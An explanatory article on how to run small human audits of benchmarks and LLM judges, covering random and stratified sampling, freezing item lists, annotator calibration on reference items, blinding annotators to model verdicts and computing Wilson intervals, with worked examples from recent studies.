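# Annotation protocols for small audit sets: calibrating annotators, shuffling items and releasing anonymised labels

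## What a small audit set is and what can go wrong with its labels

An audit set is a fixed sample of items, usually between a few tens and a few hundred, that people label to check something much larger. In AI evaluation, this is often a benchmark (a collection of test questions with stored answers), a classifier that sorts text into categories, or an *LLM judge*, a large language model that grades other models' outputs in place of a person. Reading everything would take too much work, so a few people read a sample and researchers generalise from it.

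Benchmarks need such checks because some of their stored answers are wrong. *SALUS* (2026), a study of benchmarks for turning questions into database queries, describes a manual review of 200 tasks chosen at random from the 1,534 in the development set of one such benchmark, BIRD. The reviewers found errors in 68 tasks, or 34%, and the researchers used that rate in estimating how much of the whole benchmark is faulty. *CheckerBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can write programs that find bugs in code. Three annotators independently labelled 600 items to check the verdicts of its LLM judge, Claude Opus 5. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) used a classifier to sort 3,171 chat messages into collaborative and directive ones, and three people labelled 100 of them. One large study of ChatGPT use checked its classifiers on only 149 conversations before using them to sort millions of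 messages, according to Thoughtful Technologist's commentary *How People Use ChatGPT*.

An audit can change a finding. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a language model tagged chat messages using a list of codes, and its tags were right 77.9% of the time on a sample of 560 messages. Two of the researchers then read all 133 messages that the model had tagged as a user's violent thoughts, and upheld the tag for 82 of them.

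### One audit from sampling to release

Suppose a team has used an LLM judge to mark 5,000 chatbot answers as correct or incorrect, and wants to know how often the judge is right. The team draws 100 answers at random and finalises the list before annotation starts. An *item* is one answer together with its question. Three annotators, Rosa, Tom and Ines, each mark all 100 items as correct or incorrect. A *label* is one annotator's mark on one item, so the audit yields 300 labels.

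Before they start, the annotators practise on some extra answers for which two subject experts have already settled the verdict. The settled verdict is a *reference answer*, and an item that has one is a *reference item*. During this practice, called *calibration*, the annotators label the reference items, compare their labels with the reference answers and discuss the mismatches until they apply the same standard. (Calibration of a model is unrelated and describes how well its stated probabilities match actual frequencies.) The team also mixes a few unmarked reference items in with the 100. These *seeded items* test whether an annotator still applies the standard during the real work. A few other items appear twice for the same person without warning, and these *hidden repeats* test whether the person gives the same label both times.

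Each annotator sees the answers one at a time, and an item's *position* is its place in that annotator's sequence. An *order effect* is a change in a label caused by the item's position or by the items before it. *Drift* is a gradual change in an annotator's standard over a session or across days. The team can give Rosa, Tom and Ines the same sequence, called a *shared order*, or draw a new random sequence for each of them, called an *independent shuffle*.

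After labelling, the team computes *agreement*, or how often the annotators give the same label. This can be a raw percentage or a coefficient that corrects for chance matches, such as Cohen's kappa (κ) or Krippendorff's alpha (α). A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Where the three annotators disagree, the team settles on one final label through *adjudication*, for example by majority vote or discussion. The final labels match the judge's verdicts on 88 items, so the team reports that the judge is 88% accurate.

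Finally, the team publishes a file of labels in which the *pseudonyms* A1, A2 and A3 replace the names Rosa, Tom and Ines. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of undesirable dynamics in AI, likewise calls its six annotators A1 to A6 and reports each one's agreement with the LLM judge. An annotator may still be identifiable if the file also lists *quasi-identifiers*, facts such as age, employer or working hours that can single someone out when a reader combines them.

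Three faults could undermine the 88%: the annotators may have applied different standards, their labels may depend on the order of the items, and readers may have no way to check the result. These faults occur in projects of any size, but they are worse in small ones, where the margin of error is already wide. Even if every label is right, 88 matches out of 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 80% to 93%. With 5,000 labelled items, the range would be about 87% to 89%.

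The usual formula for such ranges is also unreliable on small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small benchmarks for which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 items, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every item right, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if its accuracy were known exactly. They recommend a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson score interval, which was used for the ranges above. They studied model accuracy, but the same intervals apply to a judge's match rate, which is also a proportion. None of these intervals accounts for incorrect labels.

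### Annotators with different standards

Two careful annotators, Rosa and Tom, are told to mark answers correct or incorrect. Rosa marks an answer incorrect if it contains any false statement, but Tom does so only if the main conclusion is false.

*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) contains a likely case. Two annotators labelled the same 49 claims, agreed on 87.8% of them, and then labelled separate samples. The LLM judges agreed less with Annotator 1 than with Annotator 2, and one judge, GPT-5.2, flagged 12 claims that Annotator 1 had accepted. The researchers think the model applied a stricter rule about overstatement to borderline claims. Since the separate samples contained different claims, some of the gap may come from the claims, and the design cannot separate the two explanations.

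With three annotators, each person supplies a third of the labels. If Ines is stricter than the others and marks 12 more of the 100 answers incorrect, the average share of "correct" labels falls by four percentage points. With thirty annotators, one equally strict person would lower it by 0.4 points. A majority vote gives limited protection, because Ines decides whenever Rosa and Tom disagree. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether language models respect norms of research integrity, had three annotators label 997 responses, and each pair disagreed on between 6.8% and 9.5% of them. At that rate, Ines would decide seven to ten of the 100 answers, and if she is strict enough, all of those would be labelled "incorrect".

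Slips of attention, by contrast, fall in both directions and partly cancel, though less fully in a small set. If 5% of the final labels are wrong at random, half of them in each direction, the typical net error is about two percentage points on 100 items and about 0.2 on 10,000. Error from a difference in standards does not shrink as items are added, and only more annotators or calibration will reduce it.

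Many audits have fewer than three people. For *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, one expert labelled 320 responses to check an LLM judge, and a second expert labelled 100 of the same responses. On the most finely divided question, agreement between the two experts was only κ = 0.54, and agreement between the judge and the first expert was 0.52. The second expert's labels suggest that people also find this question hard to answer consistently, so the 0.52 looks less like a weakness of the judge than it would have without them. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues more generally that a judge's agreement with people is poor evidence of validity if the human judgments may not be valid either.

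### Labels that depend on order

One annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that after scoring several highly subjective texts in a row, they felt more alert to objectivity and tended to give the next texts lower subjectivity scores than they otherwise would have. This is one person's impression, but the paper cites studies that found similar effects in other subjective tasks.

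*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) reports how consistently two annotators labelled research papers. They judged, among other things, whether a particular phrasing was annoying, and each labelled 80 hidden repeats. The first annotator gave the same label both times on 61 of the 80, and the second on 67. The second annotator worked in two batches on different days. For papers from 2026, their rate of "annoying" labels was 5.6% in one batch and 10.0% in the next, but flat within each batch. Because the items came in random order, this change affects comparisons between groups of papers much less than it affects the overall rate.

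The same jump would have gone unnoticed in an audit of 100 items. Over two sittings of 50 items, it would appear as three "annoying" labels on the first day and five on the second, a difference no statistical test could distinguish from chance. A random order can also spread errors unevenly in a small set. If 20 of the 100 chatbot answers are incorrect, the last 25 positions will hold five of them on average, but could easily hold two or eight. If tired annotators miss errors near the end, the damage depends on how many incorrect answers fall there. Under a shared order, all three annotators see the same answers while tired and may miss the same errors, which would make the majority vote wrong while agreement looks high.

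### Results that readers cannot check

Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, tried to repeat human evaluations from natural language processing. They started with 116 suitable papers. Fewer than 5% were repeatable from public information alone, and 59 did not state the number of participants clearly. They wrote to the corresponding author of every paper, received replies for 39%, and got enough detail to continue with 20 papers. Even then, some details were still missing, including whether the evaluators had seen the items in random order. Of the six experiments they chose to repeat, only one was free of flaws, errors or bugs.

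Missing detail matters more when the numbers are small, because one annotator or a handful of adjudicated items can change the result. A reader who has the 300 labels can recompute the 88% without Ines, which is impossible from the percentage alone. A table of counts provides some of this detail. For one set of 100 items, *CheckerBench* gives all four counts: judge and human majority both positive on 59, only the judge positive on 7, only the humans positive on 4, and both negative on 30. These show that the two agreed on 89 items and that the judge labelled slightly more items positive. The annotators were not unanimous on 57 of the 600 items in the whole exercise, but showing whether the same person was outvoted each time would require labels listed by annotator. Releasing those would also expose the annotators more, since three people who may well be colleagues of the researchers are easier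 to recognise than three hundred crowdworkers.

### How papers document annotation

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on what researchers disclose. It searched the titles and abstracts of papers published in the main computational-linguistics venues between 2018 and 2025 for 34 keywords such as "human evaluation" and "annotator". Of 1,995 candidates, 1,603 described annotation by people. A language model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, read each paper and filled in a 26-category form for every annotation task in it, 2,667 tasks in total. A task is one set of instructions applied to one set of data.

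| Detail | Share of tasks that report it |
|---|---|
| How the annotators were recruited | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items labelled | 86.0% |
| Released guidelines | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotator training | 18.7% |

Papers usually report who did the annotation and how much work there was, but they seldom report the information a reader needs to judge whether the annotators shared a standard. "Training" in this study includes trial rounds and previous experience with the annotation tool as well as calibration sessions, so the figure for calibration on reference items is presumably lower than the 18.7% for training. Reporting improved between 2018–2021 and 2022–2025, with the figure for training rising from 12.9% to 21.0% and the figure for released guidelines from 20.1% to 39.8%. In the later period, papers still omitted the total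 number of annotators for almost a third of tasks.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers report less about their annotation process when the labels are used to evaluate a model than when they go into a new dataset. Evaluation papers more often left out recruitment, pay, training and quality control, and this gap lasted throughout the period studied. In a regression that held publication year constant, papers were substantially more likely to report quality-control measures for dataset-building tasks. Kunilovskaya and colleagues did not count audits of LLM judges separately, but such audits resemble model evaluation much more than dataset building.

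These rates depend on a small audit set. Twelve annotators labelled 72 tasks from 41 papers, with at least two annotators on each paper, and settled their differences by discussion or through a third annotator. The model's entries matched the settled labels 79.9% of the time (α = 0.606), about as often as two people matched each other (79.2%, α = 0.585). Agreement was lower in some categories. On recruitment, the model matched the settled label for only 59.4% of 64 tasks (α = 0.384), although some of those errors may confuse one source of annotators with another, which would not change the 90.4%. On released guidelines, α was 0.433 for the model and only 0.328 between two people, because deciding whether someone could repeat the work from the published material takes judgement. On training, the model was right for 87.5% of tasks, but an error rate of 12.5% is large compared with a reporting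 rate of 18.7%. If every error went the same way, the true rate could be as low as 6% or as high as 31%, though even at 31% more than two thirds of tasks would have no mention of training.

Annotators may have been trained even if a paper does not mention it, so the study measures what papers report rather than what researchers did. The keyword search probably also makes the field look better than it is, since it favours papers that emphasise human annotation.

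## Choosing the items and fixing them before labelling starts

A sample of 100 answers supports a claim about all 5,000 only if the team chose the 100 without regard to how they would turn out and then did not change the selection. Most of the work to ensure this happens before anyone labels an item.

*MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that followed most of the steps. Its dataset tests whether misleading text can make a language model wrongly answer a question it would otherwise get right. Each item is a multiple-choice question with three short passages. One supports the correct answer, one states a true fact about a different year, place or entity, and one is false. In October 2026, six annotators reviewed 150 of the 959 items in the main dataset to check that the passages followed this design, and they confirmed one fault.

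### The population and its strata

The team first writes down the *population*, the full list of items the result will describe. For Wang and colleagues, this was the 959 main items. The population excluded a supplement of 25 items, so the audit provides no evidence about those.

A population of model outputs also needs a cutoff date. *EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, compares its automatic judges with human readers. It froze a list of 1,440 scored outputs from the six model configurations that had finished by then, and drew 240 from it. The list included outputs with a score of zero, even where the agent had delivered no file, because a judge's mistakes do the most damage there. Leaving items off the list limits what the audit can show. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) uses a language model to collect facts about plants and animals,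 and it drew one audit sample only from rows that the model had marked as high-confidence. The first author accepted all of the first 50, but the rows where the model was less confident could be much worse.

The team can then divide the population into *strata*, groups that it samples separately. One reason is coverage. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), which audited a tool that finds bad coding practices, sampled within each software project because a few large projects would have dominated a simple random sample. Another reason is that the cases of interest may be rare. In *Dear Algo* (2026), a study of a search and recommendation system, an LLM judge had rated 2,212 results irrelevant, 14,138 partly relevant and 32,526 relevant. A simple random sample of 300 would have contained about 14 "irrelevant" results, too few to tell whether the judge was right about them. The study instead sampled 90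 irrelevant, 120 partly relevant and 90 relevant results.

However, the raw percentages in that sample no longer describe the population. Each "irrelevant" result stands for about 25 others like it, and each "relevant" one for about 361, so any overall figure has to be weighted accordingly.

### A draw that others can repeat

Even a well-meaning person who picks the items by hand may favour clear ones. A random draw prevents this, and making the draw reproducible lets readers check that it took place. The usual method is to give a random number generator a fixed starting number, the *seed*, and publish the seed and the code.

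Wang and colleagues ranked the items by hash. A *hash* is a fixed-length code that a computer calculates from a piece of data, and even a small change to the data produces an unrelated code. In a typical version of this method, the team joins the seed to each item's identifier, calculates the hash, sorts each stratum by hash and takes items from the top. The order is effectively random, but it does not depend on how the file was sorted or on the software version. Wang and colleagues used the hash function SHA-256 and the seed 20261007. They also used hashes to assign annotators and to set the order in which each annotator saw the items.

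A published seed still leaves a loophole, since a team could try several seeds and keep the sample that looks best. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, calculated how much this helps. Take 1,000 items of which ten are bad, and an auditor who inspects 100. An honest draw misses all ten with probability

$$\binom{990}{100} \Big/ \binom{1000}{100} \approx 0.35.$$

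If the owner of the data secretly makes five draws and shows the best one, the chance of showing a clean sample rises to 0.88. With fifty bad items, the best of five draws is clean only about 2% of the time. Redrawing is therefore most effective when faults are few, as is usual in a benchmark that has already passed some checks.

Their remedy is to fix the list before anyone can know the seed. The owner registers a hash of every item with independent servers. The seed then comes from a public service that emits a new random value every few seconds. A small audit can get much of the benefit by publishing a hash of its item list and naming in advance a future public random value to use as the seed. Neither version can show that the list was complete and, as Karamuk and colleagues point out, an owner who leaves the bad items off will pass.

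### Freezing the list

Once the team has drawn the sample, it records each item's identifier and exact text, and the rule for handling problems. After that, nobody may swap an item because of its labels.

Swapping even a few items after labelling can noticeably inflate the result. In the audit of the chatbot judge, the final labels matched the judge on 88 of 100 answers. Suppose the team rereads the 12 mismatches, decides that six of those questions were unclear, and replaces them with six new random ones. About five of the new items will match, raising the judge's accuracy to about 93%. This figure is biased even if the six questions really were unclear, because the team looked for unclear questions only among the mismatches and kept any that were among the 88 matches.

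Some items turn out to be unusable, so the team has to set a rule for them before labelling starts. Before review, the *EvoCowork* researchers repaired outputs that failed to display because of a technical error. Labelling an item "cannot judge" when annotators cannot decide is safer than removing it. If two of the 100 answers received that label and 88 matched, the team could report that the match rate lies between 88% and 90%. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026), at least one of the researchers found two responses from each model undecidable, and the paper reports that 41 responses remained for one model and 38 for the other.

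Wang and colleagues fixed their sample before annotation began, stored hashes of the sample and the assignments, and checked the submitted reviews against those hashes. They left the one faulty item in the dataset, so the audit still describes the version they tested their models on.

Calibration items must stay out of the sample too. Annotators who have discussed an item will tend to agree on it. If ten of 100 items were practice items with full agreement, 80% agreement on the other 90 would appear as 82%. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift*, drew ten practice items separately from their audit sample of 250 and excluded them from every statistic. With a hash ranking this takes no extra work, because the first 100 items form the audit set and the next ten are for practice. Seeded items and the second showing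 of a hidden repeat also stay out of the estimate, although annotators label them alongside the audit items.

### Hiding the model's verdicts

An annotator who can see the judge's decision is no longer an independent check on it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the effect in a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators. Crowdworkers tagged 200 quotes from community conversations with themes such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people tagged each quote, and a tag counted if at least three chose it. Some groups saw tags suggested by GPT-4, and one group saw no suggestions.

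The researchers then scored GPT-4's tags against the human ones using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the model's tags that were right with the share of the right tags it found. The same GPT-4 tags scored 0.47 against those of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions as text. Measuring agreement among annotators would not have revealed the problem, because agreement rose too. When the interface highlighted the suggestions in advance, the share of GPT-4's tags that all five annotators also chose rose from 8% to 38%.

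Schroeder and colleagues studied crowdworkers labelling subjective themes, and they note that experts might resist more. The danger remains even when there is a clear right answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emission figures that an AI system had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. Participants accepted more of the wrong figures when they had to correct each one they rejected.

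That result is relevant to the audit by Wang and colleagues. Their annotators never needed to see model responses, but every "no" required a note and a further label, while a "yes" required nothing more. Notes help whoever adjudicates, and six colleagues reviewing 50 items each may not have minded writing them. But the extra effort encourages annotators to pass items, and an audit that finds one fault in 150 is sensitive to even a few missed faults. Also asking for a short reason on a random share of the "yes" answers would make the effort more even.

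Blinding also has to cover indirect clues. If the team stratified by the judge's verdict, a file name or a block of similar items can reveal the verdict. *KernelAudit* (2026), which audits programs that check AI-written code for graphics processors, randomised the identifiers and removed verdicts, timing ratios and information about origin from what annotators received.

Fully blinded annotators overlook things that a model would catch. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which presents a dataset for inferring facts about speakers from their words, reports that annotators working through large batches often missed about half of the cases of a given label. Its annotators therefore saw the model's output, but only after recording a first judgement. An audit can do the same if it stores both labels and uses the first to measure the judge.

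### Who labels which items

In the simplest design, every annotator labels every item. Liu and colleagues had all five annotators review all 250 of their audit items, each a set of three related dialogues. Because all the annotators see the same material, any difference in their rates of "yes" must come from the annotators. Five labels per item also give a majority without another round of labelling. In that audit, a majority of annotators accepted 92.4% of the dialogues and all five accepted 83.1%, a difference that could not have been found with a single reviewer.

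Wang and colleagues split 150 items among balanced pairs of reviewers. Six people form 15 pairs, and each pair received ten items of its own. Each person belonged to five pairs and so reviewed 50 items. This took 300 reviews, whereas having everyone review every item would have taken 900.

Statisticians call this a *balanced incomplete block design*. *Statistical Methods to Support Difficult Diagnoses* defines it as a design in which every member appears in the same number of groups, every group has the same size, and every two members share a group equally often. Here the members are annotators, and the two who label an item form a group. Researchers in medicine and education have used similar schemes for years. *A new efficient trial design for assessing reliability of ankle-brachial index measures* (Endres, Hucke and colleagues, 2006) compared 18 people who measured blood pressure in the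 arm and ankle, and needed 864 measurements instead of the 5,184 in the full design. Tests in which examiners score essays or performances often use a *rater-pair design*, which *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* describes as a way to reduce the scoring load.

Balancing the pairings matters more than saving reviews. Three fixed teams of two, with 50 items each, would also produce 300 reviews and two labels per item. But if one team rejected more items than the others, nobody could tell whether its members were stricter or its items were worse. When every annotator shares items with every other, a strict one stands out because their labels can be compared with those of five partners.

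Balanced pairs need a third person to settle disagreements, because two different labels cannot form a majority. Ten shared items are too few to judge any one pair, since a single disagreement changes its agreement by ten percentage points. The comparison therefore has to pool each person's 50 items.

Whether to spend the budget on more items or on more labels per item depends on the question. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled large rating datasets to find out how many labels a study needs to show that one model is worse than another. On 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety, the cheapest successful designs mostly used 40 to 100 raters per item. On toxic comments, one rater was often enough if the study used only the most common label. They also found that treating each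 label as independent overstates the evidence. For one comparison with 5,000 labels, the *p*-value, where lower means stronger evidence, was 0.019 when the simulation ignored who had given which label and 0.045 when it kept each rater's labels together. Three hundred reviews from six people therefore carry less information than 300 from 300 people. This matters less for Wang and colleagues, whose annotators agreed on 149 of 150 items. (Agreement that lopsided makes chance-corrected coefficients unstable, so they reported the raw figure.)

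### What one fault in 150 items means

The confirmed fault concerned a question about Jamie Elliott. The passages named a James Harry Elliott but did not establish that he was the same man. One fault in 150 items is 0.67%.

The *Wilson score interval* gives the range of true rates that fit this count. If $n$ is the number of items, $\hat p$ the observed rate and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, its limits are

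$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

With $\hat p = 1/150$, the numerator is 0.0195 ± 0.0183 and the denominator is 1.0256, so the interval runs from about 0.1% to 3.7%. The usual formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, would give −0.6% to 2.0%, which includes impossible rates and leaves out plausible ones. The simple Bayesian interval that Bowyer and colleagues also recommend assumes that every rate is equally likely before seeing the data, and gives 0.2% to 3.6%.

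The 0.67% treats all 150 items alike, although Wang and colleagues sampled some strata much more heavily than others.

| Stratum | Items | Sampled | Items that each sampled item stands for | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage, different date | 200 | 15 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Minimum wage, different place | 200 | 15 | 13.3 | 0 |
| General questions, different date | 183 | 35 | 5.2 | 0 |
| General questions, different place | 184 | 35 | 5.3 | 0 |
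| Entities that share a name | 192 | 50 | 3.8 | 1 |

To estimate the rate for the whole dataset, the team multiplies each stratum's fault rate by that stratum's share of the population and adds the results:

$$\frac{192}{959} \times \frac{1}{50} = 0.0040.$$

The estimate is 0.4%, or about four faulty items out of 959. If the single fault had been among the minimum-wage questions instead, the estimate would have been 1.4%.

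The weighted estimate needs its own interval. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* keeps Wilson's equation but replaces $n$ with an *effective sample size*, the size of a simple random sample that would be equally informative. A common approximation is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For this audit, the effective sample size is about 115 and the interval is roughly 0.04% to 4.0%. Weighting has lowered the estimate but slightly raised the upper limit, because more faults could have gone undetected in the thinly sampled strata.

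When a stratum's sample contains no faults, the *rule of three* gives a quick upper limit on the fault rate. If the true fault rate is $p$, a sample of $n$ items contains no faults with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving gives the upper 95% limit, $p \approx 3/n$. Finding no faults in 30 of the 400 minimum-wage items therefore rules out only fault rates above about 10%, or 40 items. The sample adds little to the other grounds for confidence in these items: fixed templates generated their passages, and neither of the two language models that screened the dataset flagged any of them. The Wilson interval is slightly more cautious, since it leaves 2.5% in the upper tail rather than 5%. For the 50 accepted rows of plant and animal facts, it gives an upper limit of 7.1% on the error rate, compared with 6% from the rule of three.

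Under the same rule, assigning more reviewers to each item raises the limit, because the same number of reviews covers fewer items. If 300 reviews find no faults, the limit is 1% for 300 items with one reviewer each, 2% for 150 items with two, and 6% for 50 items with six. But only one of the two reviewers noticed the problem with Jamie Elliott. If a typical reviewer catches half of all faults, a pair catches three quarters. The intervals above don't account for the faults that reviewers miss, or for errors in the source facts, which annotators were told to take as correct.

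The sample size needed for a margin of error $e$ is about $z^2 p(1-p)/e^2$. At a rate near 50%, a margin of five points takes 384 items and a margin of ten takes 96. *LLM Code Smells* used this formula to get its sample size of 381 files. The formula is a poor guide when faults are rare, because a margin of five points is useless for a rate of 0.4%. McGrath and Burke (2024), in *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events*, argue for setting the margin relative to the rate. By that standard, 150 items are enough to show that a dataset is mostly sound, but not to distinguish a dataset with two faults from one with twenty.

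### When a fixed set grows old

One objection to a frozen set is that it will stop being a fair test. If a team adjusts its judge's instructions after every audit and measures again on the same 100 answers, it will end up with instructions that suit those answers. Scores can rise substantially this way without any real improvement. If 20 versions of a judge are each right 88% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the best of them will score about 94% on a set of 100. Real versions share many of their mistakes, which shrinks the gain but does not remove it. Published items can also end up in a model's training data, sometimes in a rephrased form that simple text matching does not catch. The systems being audited also change. The *EvoCowork* sample covers six configurations, and a judge that assesses their outputs well may misjudge those of a seventh.

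These are reasons to replace the set between audits, but not to change its items during one. *The Situated Identity Test* (2026) plans to use one audit to improve an automatic scorer and a separate one to measure it, and findings from the second may never change the scorer. This plan has not yet been carried out. Version numbers make the same separation possible over time. The researchers who collected plant and animal facts published two numbered audit samples so that later annotators can label the same rows.

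A hash ranking makes it easy to renew the audit set, because the next 100 items in the order form a new random sample that does not overlap with the first. If the population has changed, the team draws up a new list and chooses a new seed. Having annotators relabel some of the old items alongside the new ones is worthwhile, because otherwise the team cannot tell whether a fall in the judge's accuracy from 88% to 82% means that the judge got worse, the items got harder or the annotators became stricter.

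## Calibrating annotators on items with reference answers

In the chatbot audit, Rosa is stricter than Tom about false statements. They may not know this, since both have read the same guidelines and found them clear. Calibration should expose the difference before it affects their labels on the 100 audit items.

### Where reference answers come from

A team can verify some reference answers, for example by running a database query to see whether it returns the right rows, or by looking up a date. These checks only establish the facts, so somebody still has to decide on a rule for whether one wrong date makes a long answer incorrect.

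For most judgments, the reference answer has to come from experts. ETS (Educational Testing Service), an American testing organisation, hires people to score essays and spoken answers, and has published its methods in detail. McClellan (2010), in *Constructed-Response Scoring*, reports that at least two ETS experts independently verify the score of every response later used to check scorers. McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues (2021), in *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring*, also ask testing programmes to record the experts' names and qualifications. They warn that an example without a definite agreed score can lead scorers into errors.

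A team can also take reference items from labels it has already adjudicated. For *STaR-DRO* (2026), two trained annotators separately labelled 650 messages between patients and their care providers, and senior researchers then led meetings to settle each disagreement. Disagreements settled this way make good practice items because they show where annotators go wrong. Items both annotators agreed on have had less scrutiny, so a third person should check them before they become reference items.

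The LLM judge under audit must not supply the reference answers. Annotators calibrated on its answers would tend to agree with it, and the audit would make the judge look better than it is.

Each reference item also needs a written reason for its answer. An annotator who learns only that an answer is "incorrect" may draw the wrong lesson. In the training McClellan describes, scorers focus on why each response received its score, and online courses replace the trainer's explanation with long written commentaries. A written reason also gives annotators something specific to challenge if they think the reference answer is wrong.

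### Covering every label and the hard cases

Ten practice items drawn at random may include too few incorrect answers. If a fifth of the chatbot answers are incorrect, ten random answers will include at most one incorrect answer 38% of the time. Annotators would get almost no practice with the "incorrect" label, which matters most.

The mix of correct answers in the practice questions can also affect how annotators label the real items. Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010), in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, split 255 crowdworkers among five versions of a task in which they sorted a shop's search results into four categories. The versions differed only in this mix. Majority votes were most accurate, at 87.7%, when the practice answers were split almost evenly between "matching" and "not matching". When the practice questions had roughly the same mix as the real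 items, of which 82.7% were "not matching", accuracy was 85%, barely better than always answering "not matching". Le and colleagues think that workers noticed which answer was most common and then missed the exceptions. The differences are small, and only 17 to 37 workers passed the training in each version, so this is weak evidence for an exactly even split, but better evidence against letting one label dominate.

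In the chatbot audit, the experts could label the 40 answers that follow the audit set in the hash ranking. They would expect about eight to be incorrect, and could then choose a dozen practice items with similar numbers of correct and incorrect answers. Some of these should be borderline, since annotators rarely disagree about obvious cases. McCaffrey and colleagues add that the examples should include unusual responses, such as off-topic or unscorable ones. For a chatbot, those might be refusals or answers to a question with a false premise.

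*Guidelines for Constructed-Response and Other Performance Assessments* (Baldwin, Fowles and Livingston, 2005) describes two kinds of examples that ETS uses, benchmarks and rangefinders. A *benchmark* is a clear example that scorers see with its score. *Rangefinders* usually come without their scores, and scorers practise on sets of them that include better and worse responses at each level. A small audit can do the same by printing a few clear examples in the guidelines and keeping the borderline ones for practice.

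Borderline items are less suitable as seeded items, which the team mixes into the real work without flagging them. If an annotator gets one wrong, the team cannot tell whether the annotator has stopped applying the standard or made a defensible call. McClellan explains that ETS chooses clear examples to monitor its scorers for this reason. But an annotator can do well on all of them and still draw the line in the wrong place on hard items. To catch this, ETS also has two people score a random selection of ordinary responses.

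### A calibration round, step by step

The annotators begin by reading the guidelines. Under *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026), written for Chinese court decisions, a trainer explains the guidelines clause by clause, then each annotator rereads them alone and confirms that they have understood. Under the first version of the chatbot audit's guidelines, annotators mark an answer correct if it "answers the question accurately".

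Rosa, Tom and Ines then label the practice items alone and note a reason for each label. One item asks when Apollo 11 landed on the Moon. The chatbot gives the right date, 20 July 1969, but adds that Neil Armstrong and Michael Collins walked on the surface. In fact Collins stayed in orbit, and Buzz Aldrin walked with Armstrong.

| | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | Incorrect | A reader would come away with a false belief about who walked on the Moon |
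| Rosa | Incorrect | Collins did not walk on the Moon |
| Tom | Correct | The question asks only for the date, and the date is right |
| Ines | Correct | The date is right, and the rest looked fine |

Tom and Ines gave the same wrong label for different reasons. Tom saw the error and thought it irrelevant, whereas Ines did not notice it. Comparing their labels with the reference answer would not reveal this difference. A clearer rule will help Tom, but Ines needs an instruction to look up names and dates. At ETS, the trainer asks all the scorers for their scores before discussing the official one, so that they can't adjust their account once they know the answer.

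The team now amends the guidelines so that annotators mark an answer incorrect if any factual statement in it is false, even one the question did not ask for, but accept ordinary rounding. The team also adds the Apollo answer as an example. Rules like this work better when they replace words of degree with things that people can check. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* gives an example from a reading test. The original criterion was a "thorough and accurate" explanation with at least two details that clearly supported the argument. The revised criterion was the required concept and two supporting details. Changes of this kind raised agreement by up to 30%. The revision also drops the requirement that the explanation be thorough, and the Center cautions that new wording must still fit the purpose of the question.

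The same caution applies to the chatbot audit. Rosa's rule is easy to apply, but long answers will fail it more often than short ones. The team should adopt it only if the LLM judge's instructions contain the same rule. If the judge is supposed to ignore harmless side remarks, Tom is right and the experts must change their reference answer.

After the amendment, the annotators label new practice items, because they will remember the answers to the old ones. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) recommends a second round with the same people to check that the changes have solved the problem, and reports that two rounds are usually enough. One new chatbot answer states that Canberra is Australia's capital and largest city. It is incorrect, because Sydney is larger, and it tests whether Tom now counts errors in side remarks. Another gives the height of Mount Everest as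 about 8,850 metres. The official figure is 8,849 metres, so this answer is correct, and it tests whether Rosa accepts rounding.

If the annotators pass, the team locks the guidelines with a version number and a date. Any later change would split the audit, with, say, the first 40 items labelled under one rule and the last 60 under another. Questions that come up during labelling go into a log for adjudication. The team excludes the practice labels from the result. The Chinese legal guidelines likewise describe their pilot stage as a test of the guidelines rather than a way to produce usable data.

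### Shorter rounds in recent audits

Many teams skip some of these steps. In their August 2026 audit of dialogues with a database assistant, Liu and colleagues allowed one hour for the ten practice items. Each item contained three dialogues and a total of 15 yes-or-no questions, so an annotator who answered all 150 would have had 24 seconds for each, with no time left for discussion.

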